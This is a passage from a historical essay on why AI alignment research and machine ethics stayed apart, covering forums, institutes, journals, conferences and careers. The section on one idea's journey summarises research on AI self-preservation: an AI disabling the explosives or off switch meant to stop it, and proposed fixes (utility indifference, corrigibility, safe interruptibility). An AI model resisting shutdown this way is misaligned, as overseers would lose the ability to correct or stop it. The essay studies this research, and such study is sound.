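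Readers responded on mailing lists. The main one, SL4, discussed subjects including superintelligent AI and existential risk. Its first email was sent on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist whose paper the Arlington organisers later turned down, wrote a critique of SIAI's theory for these readers. He objected, among other things, that SIAI had overlooked the importance of politics in making AI safe. Yudkowsky (2003) replied on 10 May on SL4 and a list about artificial general intelligence.

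Hibbard's criticism was as serious as a referee's might have been, but nobody on a mailing list could require Yudkowsky to revise. Outsiders were also unlikely to find the exchange. A machine ethicist preparing a paper for the 2005 symposium could have found *Creating Friendly AI* by searching the web, but probably wouldn't have known to look for two years of emails about it.

### Blogs, reports and journals, 2006 to 2014

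*Overcoming Bias*, the blog that led to LessWrong, was connected to a university through FHI. It started in November 2006, and Sandberg counts it as part of FHI's public outreach. Its two main writers were Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate, and it was generally about how to reason better. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the first material for LessWrong, and Hanson kept *Overcoming Bias* as a personal blog. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* describes the new site as partly a way of finding and training future AI safety researchers.

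Yudkowsky's daily posts attracted a large readership with a general interest in rationality. Academics looking for alignment research on LessWrong had to find it among discussions of many other topics. Activity on the site fell in 2015 and 2016, and some users declared it dead. A team led by Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017, according to Ruben Bloom's *A Brief History of LessWrong*.

Both institutes also issued technical reports. MIRI's best known report was its first research agenda (2014), which set out mathematical problems about how an AI should reason and make decisions. MIRI's staff published it themselves and discussed it on LessWrong. FHI issued 18 reports between 2008 and 2019. FHI's *Archived Papers* says that some papers were too short, too technical or too far from mainstream interests for a journal, though the reports it lists include Drexler's long *Reframing Superintelligence*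 (2019).

"Racing to the Precipice", a mathematical model of AI developers who neglect safety to finish first, appeared as an FHI report in 2013 and as an article in *AI and Society* in 2016. Sandberg's references include FHI papers in three journals where machine ethicists had also published, one of which was *AI and Society*.

| Journal | Machine ethics | FHI |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* | Allen, Varner and Zinser on artificial moral agents (2000) | Vincent Müller's introduction to the risks of general AI (2014) |
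| *Minds and Machines* | The Andersons' report on the 2005 symposium (2007) | Bostrom, "The Superintelligent Will" (2012); Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on confining an AI that only answers questions (2012) |
| *AI and Society* | Susan Anderson on Asimov; Wallach, Allen and Smit on top-down and bottom-up methods | Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, "Racing to the Precipice" (2016) |

Bostrom's 2012 article is about as central to alignment as any paper of the period. In it, he argues that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, and that machines with many different goals would share intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. The article appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a peer-reviewed journal, and a machine ethicist who read the journal regularly would almost certainly have seen it. If machine ethicists made little use of the article,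 a lack of peer review was not the reason. But these few papers all came from one institute at a famous university, so we can't infer from them how the same journals would have treated a manuscript from SIAI.

Bostrom's AI chapter grew into a book, *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller and reached far more people. Bostrom showed an early manuscript to participants at an FHI conference in January 2011, and Oxford University Press published the book in 2014, five years after publishing *Moral Machines*. *Superintelligence* also discussed coherent extrapolated volition at some length, so the idea reached readers of academic books ten years after Yudkowsky posted it on SIAI's website.

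### One idea from a forum post to a conference paper

An idea about switching off an AI appeared in nearly all these outlets between 2010 and 2016. An AI with a goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal afterwards. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to remove that reason in a LessWrong post and an FHI technical report called "Utility indifference". Armstrong imagined a guard who is ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would try to disable the explosives. Armstrong suggested changing its utility function, the score it tries to maximise, so that it would expect the same score whether or not the explosives went off.

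Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky developed the idea in "Corrigibility", a paper for a 2015 workshop at AAAI's main conference. They replaced the explosives with a shutdown button and gave the AI two scores, one for its normal task and one for shutting down. If somebody pressed the button, the AI would receive its shutdown score plus a correction:

Correction = expected normal score if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown score if somebody does

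Suppose the AI expects 10 points from its normal task and 2 from shutting down. The correction is 8, so it expects 10 points either way and gains nothing by protecting or pressing the button.

The workshop paper also listed requirements for a good solution, and Armstrong's method failed some of them. An indifferent AI has no reason to keep the button working or to build the same shutdown behaviour into other AIs it creates. The four researchers had turned a suggestion into a stated problem with a partial solution, and they said clearly that the problem remained open.

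The third version was "Safely Interruptible Agents", by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong. It appeared in 2016 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), which reviews full papers. Orseau and Armstrong considered an agent that learns by trial and error while people sometimes interrupt it. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or get a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person carries the robot back in, so it may learn to stay indoors even on dry days. They defined a safely interruptible agent as one that still learns the best behaviour for a world without interruptions. They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already has this property under certain conditions, and that Sarsa, another standard method, needs a small change.

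The full conference paper came six years after the forum post. In that time the mathematics became more precise and the question became narrower. The 2016 theorems deal with interruptions that distort a robot's training, which is a smaller problem than a superintelligent machine that disables its off switch, and they don't solve the larger one. But the research had started with the larger problem, and alignment researchers could publish part of it at a respected conference once they had put it in terms that machine learning researchers used. Armstrong worked at Oxford and Orseau at DeepMind, so the paper's acceptance doesn't show how reviewers treated people without academic or industrial colleagues.

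### Machine learning conferences, 2015 to 2019

FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008 and its first conference specifically on AI in January 2011. The speakers in 2011 included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a new company. In 2013 FHI hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote. But many AI practitioners still doubted that AI safety had any real science in it. Sandberg says that FHI members began to attend and publish at AI conferences regularly, both in response to this doubt and out of interest in the work.

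Russell founded CHAI in 2016. That year Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues presented "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They modelled alignment as a game between a person and a robot. Both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to learn it by watching the person, who therefore has a reason to teach as well as act.

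Company teams published in the same places. At NIPS in 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an agent without writing down its goal. People watched pairs of short video clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. A second program learned to predict these choices, and the agent learned to behave in ways the program predicted people would prefer. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method later became important in training language models.

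Preprints also became more important. In June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley posted "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on the preprint server arXiv. It described practical problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when its only goal is to remove dirt. Although it remained a preprint, it became one of the most widely read papers in the field. A paper could now reach machine learning researchers without peer review if its authors worked at institutions those researchers respected and wrote in their style.

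MIRI took part in this change too. Its staff and associates co-authored two papers at UAI in 2016, including "Safely Interruptible Agents". Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had at least two papers at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning, according to a publication list from the institute. One, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, was about whether an agent that has learned to avoid danger in a few environments will also avoid it in new ones.

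By 2019, many alignment researchers were submitting their work to peer review, mostly at machine learning conferences. Machine ethicists used robotics conferences, philosophy journals and meetings on AI and society. Although both fields were now publishing through academic channels, they still shared few venues. Differences in training explain this better than peer review does, because computer scientists were now doing much of the alignment work and sending it to the conferences they knew.

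### How the AI Alignment Forum chose its members

The LessWrong team opened the AI Alignment Forum for testing in July 2018 and launched it on 29 October. It replaced a small forum that MIRI had run for its own research programme. According to *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, a few administrators invited the members during the test. At launch the forum had between 50 and 100 members, mostly researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI and their collaborators. The team expected this number to grow slowly.

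Anybody could read the forum, but only members could post there directly. For everyone else, Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, described a route through LessWrong:

1. A newcomer posts or comments on LessWrong, which is open to all.
2. A forum member who thinks the contribution is good enough promotes it to the Alignment Forum.
3. Members vote on it. The site keeps their votes as a separate score, apart from the newcomer's general score on LessWrong.
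4. If members often promote the newcomer's work and give it many votes, the software recommends the newcomer to the moderators.
5. The moderators decide whether to offer membership.

Votes could therefore bring a person to the moderators' attention but could not make anyone a member. Full-time researchers in neighbouring fields could also use an application form, so a machine ethicist could have applied without ever having written on LessWrong.

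Comments and votes partly served as peer review, but they came after a post was public, and the author could ignore them. A low score made a post harder to find but didn't remove it. Feedback came quickly and from people who knew the subject well, but most of them had helped form the field's views. A referee from moral philosophy might have raised questions that didn't occur to them.

The organisers surveyed 34 early users on how often they wanted to see each of eight types of post. Theoretical research like MIRI's or CHAI's scored highest, at 4.4 out of 5, and machine learning research like OpenAI's or DeepMind's scored 4.2. None of the eight types was moral philosophy or machine ethics. The organisers wrote the list, so this omission is better evidence of what they expected members to want than of what members actually wanted.

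The AI Alignment Forum's rules became slightly more open in 2021. Non-members could then submit work directly and get a decision within three days, with at least a one-sentence explanation if moderators rejected it. But the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* said that working professionally on alignment was not enough for membership. Several existing members had to be excited about the person's work.

So alignment researchers had their own kind of standing, which a university post did not automatically provide. An established philosopher could have been an unknown newcomer on the forum. This complicates the explanation based on standing, which otherwise seems to apply only to machine ethicists ignoring outsiders. The effect before 2020 must have been small, though, because the forum had existed for only 14 months by the end of 2019 and its members had always been free to read machine ethics.

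### MIRI's non-disclosure policy

Unlike the university and company teams, MIRI announced on 22 November 2018 that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, prepared the announcement with other staff.

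One reason to withhold research was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. MIRI's *2018 update* compares two possible cases. Alignment research might produce ideas like interval arithmetic, which lets a computer track its rounding errors but does not make ordinary calculations faster. In that case, MIRI should share them widely. It might also produce ideas like probability theory, which helped researchers develop modern machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of idea it would find.

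Soares also expected the policy to speed up the research. MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they did not have to judge the danger of each idea before saying it. He expected them to spend less time explaining unfinished work to people who often misunderstood it. Soares wrote that academic papers were a poor fit in any case, because no AI venue wanted results that mainly made a basic question slightly less confusing.

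MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. It would get less outside criticism, find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and give donors less evidence of what they were funding. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) still reported three new research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and predicted six to eight hires by the end of 2019.

The policy did not stop all publication. That autumn, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski published a series on the Alignment Forum about "embedded agency", the problem of an AI that is part of the world it reasons about. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published a paper on inner alignment, the problem behind the coin-collecting agent that learned the wrong goal. MIRI had listed the paper as forthcoming in its late 2018 fundraiser.

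Machine ethicists didn't read MIRI's private work because MIRI had chosen not to publish it, not because reviewers had rejected it. But this policy dated only from the last 13 months of the period, so it can't explain why the two fields had already been separate for over a decade.

### The institutions after 2019

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The Faculty of Philosophy had barred it from raising money or hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, had left the university in 2021 and become an independent organisation. Sandberg, who worked at FHI, blames university bureaucracy for the closure, but warns that his account is not unbiased. He says staff once had to read and write 308 emails before they could use a small grant that the funder and the university had both approved. Oxford called the closure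 a "difficult decision" in a statement that LessWrong users discussed under *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*.

MIRI has continued to operate without being part of a university. In late 2020 it said that the research directions behind its non-disclosure policy had largely failed, and it later put most of its effort into public communication and policy. The Longterm Wiki's copy of MIRI's website from March 2026 still describes it as a charity, and its headquarters are in Berkeley. The team that runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum became a separate organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, in 2021.

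CSER became part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, and CHAI stayed at Berkeley. FLI moved further into public campaigning, most visibly with its March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

DeepMind merged with another Google research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, and OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation in 2025. From about 2022, both companies restricted what their researchers could publish, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A former OpenAI employee told the magazine that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering to the company. Company researchers had published fairly freely up to 2019, so the record of their work from that period is probably more complete than the later record.

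## Training, careers and academic standing

Before 2015, the leading people in machine ethics and alignment differed more in who employed them than in what they had studied. Both fields included philosophers and computer scientists. But the best-known machine ethicists all had university posts of some kind, while about half of the best-known alignment researchers worked for SIAI, a charity that could publish and hire without academic approval.

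### Sixteen researchers

The tables below cover eight prominent people from each field. Seven of the machine ethicists contributed to the 2005 symposium, and the eighth, Ronald Arkin, led the best-known project on ethical constraints for armed robots. Six of the alignment researchers did much of the most discussed work at SIAI and FHI, and the other two were computer scientists at Berkeley. Choosing people by prominence leaves out anyone who tried to enter either field and gave up. A blank means the detail is uncertain, not that the person had no degree.

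| Machine ethicist | Highest degree | Discipline | Employer before 2015 | Main outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Anderson | PhD | Computer science | University of Hartford | AI magazines and symposia |
| Susan Leigh Anderson | PhD | Philosophy | University of Connecticut | AI magazines, *AI and Society* |
| Colin Allen | PhD | Philosophy | Texas A&M University, then Indiana University | Journals, *Moral Machines* |
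| Wendell Wallach | | Bioethics | Yale University | Journals, *Moral Machines* |
| James Moor | PhD | Philosophy | Dartmouth College | Philosophy journals |
| Selmer Bringsjord | PhD | Philosophy | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | AI magazines and conferences |
| Ronald Arkin | PhD | Computer science | Georgia Institute of Technology | Robotics conferences |
| Marcello Guarini | | Philosophy | University of Windsor | Journals and AI magazines |

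| Alignment researcher | Highest degree | Discipline | Employer before 2015 | Main outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | None | Self-taught | SIAI, later MIRI | Web documents, LessWrong |
| Nick Bostrom | PhD | Philosophy | Oxford University (FHI) | Philosophy journals, *Superintelligence* |
| Luke Muehlhauser | | | SIAI, later MIRI | LessWrong, MIRI's website |
| Carl Shulman | | | SIAI, later MIRI | Institute reports, conference papers |
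| Stuart Armstrong | DPhil | Mathematics | Oxford University (FHI) | FHI reports, journals, LessWrong |
| Nate Soares | | | MIRI | Technical reports |
| Paul Christiano | PhD (2017) | Computer science | University of California, Berkeley (doctoral student) | Personal blog |
| Stuart Russell | PhD | Computer science | University of California, Berkeley | AI conferences, a textbook |

Philosophers outnumbered computer scientists among the machine ethicists. The alignment group was more mixed, but the table has blanks for three of its members, all at SIAI or MIRI, so it doesn't show how much formal training the group had. Muehlhauser, who ran the institute for several years, remarked on the institute's lack of trained philosophers.

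Some researchers also combined subjects in ways that their discipline labels don't show. Moor took a first degree in mathematics before a doctorate in the philosophy of science. John Sullins completed a doctoral thesis in 2002, a computational study of ethics and morality. His paper on artificial life and moral agents appeared alongside one by Allen and colleagues in 2005. A student could therefore train for machine ethics before the field had a textbook. But anyone who wanted to write a thesis on Friendly AI in 2002 would have needed a supervisor who took the subject seriously, and Oxford did not yet have FHI.

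### What universities and donors paid for

University committees count reviewed publications when they hire and promote people. Michael Anderson was still an associate professor in 2010, according to the Andersons' contributor note for *Scientific American*, so his articles could count towards a promotion. Susan Leigh Anderson had retired from teaching philosophy by then and had less to gain from publishing. Between them, they had a doctorate and a university career in each of the disciplines that machine ethics needed, which hardly anyone in alignment could match.

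Professional societies also rewarded researchers with prizes and posts, which make a researcher's name familiar to colleagues who have never read the research. The International Association for Computing and Philosophy gave Sullins its Herbert A. Simon Award, and Anthony Beavers, a philosopher at the University of Evansville who worked on machine ethics, served as its president.

A donor-funded institute could pay for work that no journal had accepted, if its donors thought it worthwhile. FHI was an intermediate case. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, describes how James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of that money founded FHI and was enough to pay a few people for three years. Bostrom looked for "brainpower especially" and a willingness to work on questions that had no clear method yet. A philosophy department would normally want a specialist who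 had already published on a recognised topic. FHI's researchers had to meet both standards because outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels.

Machine ethics and alignment researchers also had different sources of money. The Andersons had a grant from the National Science Foundation, and Arkin had money from the US Army. Federal agencies have had little interest in funding alignment research, according to Transformer, so most organisations in the field turned to donors. Many of these donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with people's money and careers. Its largest funder of AI work, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024. Far less money was available before 2015, but donors could already judge someone's ideas by reading their blog, without relying on journals.

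Alignment groups could also hire people they knew personally rather than relying on a publication list. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently recruited for a small team, told Transformer that it was much easier to hire someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". Altair was describing practice in about 2025, when the field was much bigger, but personal ties probably mattered at least as much in 2010, when SIAI had only a few staff.

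These rewards made early choices hard to reverse, so even researchers who didn't dislike the other field had reason to stay in their own. After five years at SIAI, a researcher might have dozens of influential posts but almost nothing that a university hiring committee would count, and a machine ethicist's long list of journal articles earned equally little standing on LessWrong.

The division between universities and donors was never complete, and it is now even less clear. Shazeda Ahmed, who has studied the AI safety community, described one example in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). In 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for some computer science professors to spend a semester on research instead of teaching. Some of them regarded the money as an ordinary grant and didn't ask what views had motivated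 it.

### Bostrom, Wallach and the training explanation

Training alone does not seem to have kept machine ethics and alignment research apart. Bostrom was better placed than other alignment researchers to reach machine ethicists. He was a philosopher, he had taken part in the Baden-Baden workshops that Allen, Wallach and the Andersons also attended, and he published in *Minds and Machines*, as the Andersons did. Machine ethicists could follow his arguments without further training, but they seldom built on them because they were working on a different problem. Bostrom mainly asked what a superintelligent machine would do in pursuit of whatever goal it had, while machine ethicists mostly asked which principles to give a much simpler machine.

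Wallach studied at Wesleyan University and Harvard, then worked as a scholar at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, outside the usual path to a professorship. He still co-chaired the early workshops and co-wrote *Moral Machines*, so machine ethicists did not insist on a conventional career. Unlike Yudkowsky, though, he had the advantages of a Yale affiliation and a regular co-author, Allen, who was an established philosopher.

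That fits the explanation based on academic standing fairly well, but Wallach also worked on the questions that Allen and the Andersons were asking. Cloos, who wrote the household robot paper, had neither a university affiliation nor a co-author, and the organisers of the 2005 symposium accepted that paper too. Wallach and Cloos worked on the same subject, which may have counted for more than their standing, at least while the field was small.

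Armstrong's career is also hard to explain by training. He was a mathematician, but in 2012 he published in a philosophy journal with Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who both worked at FHI. With these colleagues, his mathematical training was evidently not much of an obstacle.

Russell already had as much standing as any computer scientist when he took up alignment publicly in about 2014. Transformer names him and Bostrom as established academics who brought the subject to mainstream machine learning researchers. Russell's reputation did much less to connect alignment with machine ethics, because he and the CHAI team wrote mainly for machine learning conferences. Academic standing is specific to a discipline, so Allen's name would have meant little at NIPS, and few moral philosophers would have had a reason to read a paper there because Russell had written it.

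The training explanation therefore holds only in a weaker form. Researchers' degrees affected where they published and whose opinions they cared about, but did not determine whether they could understand the other field's work. The explanation fits the period after 2015, when many computer scientists entered alignment research, better than the earlier years when Bostrom and Yudkowsky were the field's main authors.

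### How academics regarded alignment

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal who works on alignment, told Transformer that most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Her comparison suggests that some academics distrusted the way alignment's supporters behaved. If so, a few more doctorates at MIRI would not have improved the field's standing much.

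Krueger has also explained on LessWrong how the site could put academics off. Its users had sometimes confidently asserted claims they had not established, such as that AIs will be rational agents. Some senior researchers concluded that people there knew too little to see how much they were missing. Krueger has also said that machine learning researchers and people worried about existential risk each fail to appreciate the other's point of view.

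Krueger and Saphra both work in machine learning and were looking back from about 2025. Their accounts are good evidence of what computer scientists thought, but neither was describing machine ethicists. The closest evidence about machine ethicists is Michael Anderson's recollection that other researchers dismissed machine ethics as science fiction. Researchers dismissed in this way had a reason to avoid a subject that sounded even more like science fiction.

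Ahmed, who took a doctorate at Berkeley's School of Information, remembers that people interested in AI and existential risk came to academic and industry events throughout that time, where they formed a close-knit group on the edge of the main conversations. For part of the same period, Russell ran a research centre on alignment at the same university, so academic opinion was not uniform even on one campus.

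By the end of the period, the organisers of NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), ICML and AAAI, three of the largest AI conferences, no longer treated AI safety as too strange to discuss, whatever individual academics said in private. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still describes AI safety as a "nascent research community" with no independent conference, but adds that workshops and panels on the subject had become regular events at all three.

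Some AI researchers were probably indifferent to alignment in earlier years because they had never considered it. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The topics included the alignment problem and whether they would want to work on it. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Researchers with firm, well-informed objections would not usually change their minds after an hour's talk. The figure is only a rough guide, because it is self-reported and Gates wanted to encourage alignment research. In a follow-up, *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for ways to tell in advance which conversations would go well, and described the process as messy.

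By 2025 Saphra was calling AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years, and getting in was nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Companies had also become more attractive than universities to many researchers. According to Transformer, the average doctoral student in computer science earned about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, and Krueger said that many people felt they had to work in industry to study the best models.

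Some researchers in natural language processing now had a different complaint. Transformer reported their frustration that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, ignored mainstream academic venues and so kept rediscovering existing methods. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical account of AI safety's history and politics, still calls the community insular and says that it developed mainly outside universities. Alignment had gained academic standing, but its researchers still did not routinely read work from other fields, which suggests that low standing was not the only reason for the old separation.

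### An outside study of the AI safety community

In 2022 Ahmed, then at Princeton, and four colleagues began to study how people build and maintain this community through their social life, ideas and organisations. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in 2024 in *First Monday*, an online journal about the internet and society.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes its study as an ethnography, which is based on close observation of a group's everyday practice. The group started with the recipients of FTX Future Fund grants and with 80,000 Hours, a careers service run by effective altruists. The paper analyses four settings: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, AI safety research, and prize competitions. Because it was not a survey, it cannot be used to estimate what share of alignment researchers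 held a given view or degree.

Ahmed has also talked about interviewing people in the field and finding most of them "very earnest". Some of those interviews may come from different research, because a notice for Ahmed's talk at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, mentions two joint projects, one on the culture of AI safety and one on how people working on alignment do their jobs.

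The paper's main conclusion is that several overlapping groups, interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future, have merged into a single "epistemic community", meaning people who share both values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research support each other. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted by other members. The student can do all this without taking a course in moral philosophy or even hearing of machine ethics.

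Ahmed gave more detail about the members in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. Most had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some philosophy or physics. They read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They published research on web forums without peer review and quickly built on each other's posts, because they felt the problem was urgent. Ahmed thought that they were less interdisciplinary than people supposed and that they picked out the parts of philosophy that suited them.

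On this account, training seems to continue after a degree. The alignment community taught newcomers which authors to read and which questions mattered, much as a graduate school does. A trained philosopher who entered the field this way could have learned the alignment literature without reading *Moral Machines*.

Ahmed also said on the podcast that many people most wanted a community where they could discuss these ideas, be taken seriously and avoid stigma. Some wore clothing with effective altruist slogans while insisting that they were not effective altruists and just liked the company. If alignment researchers stayed on their own forums partly because they expected ridicule elsewhere, their apparently free choice was partly a reaction to academic attitudes, which a count of rejected manuscripts would not show.

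The study has several weaknesses as evidence about the years before 2020. It describes a community that had recently received a lot of money and public attention, although it traces that community's origins to the early 2000s. It deliberately does not examine parallel groups in depth, so it has no comparison with machine ethics. That matters because machine ethics was also close-knit. The researchers were not neutral either. On Hendrix's podcast, Ahmed spoke of the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety and urged policymakers to spend their time on more tractable problems.

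The paper's peer review was unusual. Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Several of the papers had not been accepted elsewhere, and Metcalf said earlier reviewers had called some of them too negative about the computing community or too general. The critics of alignment had met the kind of resistance that alignment researchers feared, and they responded similarly, by finding a venue where sympathetic colleagues reviewed their work.

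Ahmed and colleagues have received little direct reply. When someone posted their paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one reader complained that the main point was hard to find, and the discussion ended after three comments. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* accepts their description and objects only that they proposed no standards for research. It offers its own code, which would require researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders could check their claims.

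Insiders have made some of the same criticisms. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked each of them what mistakes the community had made, and their answers included being too insular, relying too much on theoretical argument, and putting people off with extreme views. The sample is not representative, but these experts had no obvious reason to make their own field look bad.

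### Boundary work

Sociologists of science use Thomas Gieryn's 1983 term "boundary work" for the way groups mark off what counts as proper research. People pick out certain features of science, such as its methods, its values or who practises it, and use them to place some other activity outside science. This often serves a purpose, such as protecting the reputation or funding of those who draw the line.

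In their writing, the Andersons kept to immediate, practical problems so that colleagues would take them seriously, as Michael Anderson later explained.

Supporters of alignment research also distinguished it from neighbouring fields. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Ahmed recalls that it used to present AI safety as neglected on the grounds that everybody was working on ethics and nobody on existential risk. This way of ranking problems created an incentive to treat neighbouring fields as separate, because counting their research as work on the same problem would make that problem look less neglected to a donor or a student choosing a career.

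Researchers still disagree about what counts as AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, includes only peer-reviewed work and acknowledges that this leaves out research on forums. That rule is sensible for a review, but it also excludes much of what MIRI produced. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a much broader definition, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. Their definition conflicts with the tendency to reserve the term for catastrophic risks. It would include research on bias and privacy, as well as some machine ethics.

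Boundary work helps explain why two fields with so much in common kept stressing their differences, and why the line between them moved when incentives changed. In other cases the term adds nothing. Saying that academics "did boundary work" when they called alignment fringe only repeats that they called it fringe. It doesn't show whether they were right about the quality of the research, or whether any editor rejected a paper as a result. The term also explains little where the cause was simple ignorance, since a machine ethicist who had never heard of LessWrong was not excluding anyone.

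## What alignment researchers said about journals and peer review

Since at least 2011, alignment researchers have argued in public about whether to write for academic journals. Those who didn't cited time, readership and usefulness much more often than rejection of their own papers. Their statements are good evidence of why they thought they were avoiding journals, but not of how editors would have treated papers they never submitted.

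### Muehlhauser's case for journals

In early 2011 Luke Muehlhauser had just left a job in IT to write about Friendly AI, and SIAI had accepted him as a visiting fellow. He estimated that he had read about 80% of the machine ethics literature. He wrote on LessWrong that, on the most important questions, the field had not quite caught up with what Yudkowsky was thinking in about 2001. In a footnote, he added that machine ethicists had also made valuable contributions.

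Muehlhauser put part of the blame on SIAI. After ten years it had no papers in established peer-reviewed journals, which he thought was true of almost no other research institute of that age. Not publishing in journals had saved its researchers from reading hundreds of papers, most of which he considered useless, and from learning to write in the expected style. But SIAI had never explained its ideas to academics in their own language and journals. He gave the example of Gert-Jan Lokhorst, a philosopher interested in the same problems, who might never have heard of Yudkowsky or might not have had time to risk on work that hadn't been peer reviewed.

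By Muehlhauser's account, each side neglected the other's work. He thought SIAI was right and the machine ethicists were behind, so his judgment of their work should be discounted somewhat, but he had no reason to invent SIAI's own reading habits. One commenter doubted the explanation, and the two of them guessed at how machine ethicists behaved, though they could have asked them. The commenter argued that *Time* magazine had mentioned Friendly AI, so a curious machine ethicist could have looked it up. Muehlhauser replied that academics always have more to read than they have time for, and that peer review is a useful filter. They might open "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", meet unfamiliar terms within a few pages and give up.

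He listed four journals where work on "machine ethics aka Friendly AI" usually appeared: *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, *Minds and Machines*, *Ethics and Information Technology*, and *AI and Society*. All four had already published people from the 2005 symposium. His list of leading researchers included Yudkowsky alongside the Andersons, Allen, Wallach and Moor. He considered machine ethics and Friendly AI the same subject, and thought SIAI was missing from its journals.

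Muehlhauser's practical advice partly supports the explanation based on standing. He wrote that the easiest way into a philosophy journal was to be a respected academic at a major university, and the next easiest was to co-author with one. But he said unknown authors did get published if they used the right style, cited the right literature, and asked the philosophers they discussed for comments on a draft. He suggested that they start with less prestigious journals. He was passing on what published philosophers had said, because he had never published in a philosophy journal himself, which he said was largely because he had never tried.

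### Rewriting "Coherent Extrapolated Volition"

To show the work involved, Muehlhauser imagined that he and Yudkowsky were preparing Yudkowsky's 2004 paper for a journal that year. They would begin by stating its subject, which was how to design an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically. Only about two dozen works on that subject existed in 2004, and the field had no settled name. Yudkowsky called it "Friendly AI", Danielson called it "artificial morality", and Allen and colleagues called it "computational ethics". Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky would cite this literature, choose a term and define it.

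A journal version would also drop the word "volition". Yudkowsky had introduced it with an example in which you choose box A over box B because you guess that it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. He said that your decision was for box A but your volition was for box B. A philosopher would say, without needing a new word, that you wanted the diamond as an end and box A only as a means, and that you were wrong about where the diamond was. Philosophers already had a large literature on informed desires, meaning what people would want if they knew all the facts. Muehlhauser named a paper by David Sobel as one of the most important in that literature, and said a journal would expect the authors to pick one version of this vocabulary and cite the people who used it.

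"Extrapolation" was a harder case because Yudkowsky used it both for correcting a factual mistake, as with the boxes, and for changing the things people want for their own sake, as when he asked what we would wish if we "had grown up farther together". Suppose a man wants revenge on a neighbour who he believes poisoned his dog. If he learns that somebody else did it, he will want to punish that person instead, and his underlying wish for revenge stays the same. If he had grown up among gentler people, he might not want revenge on anyone. An AI that corrects his mistake still serves his own aims, but one that acts on the wishes he would have had after a different childhood has to decide which childhood counts, and he may not accept the result.

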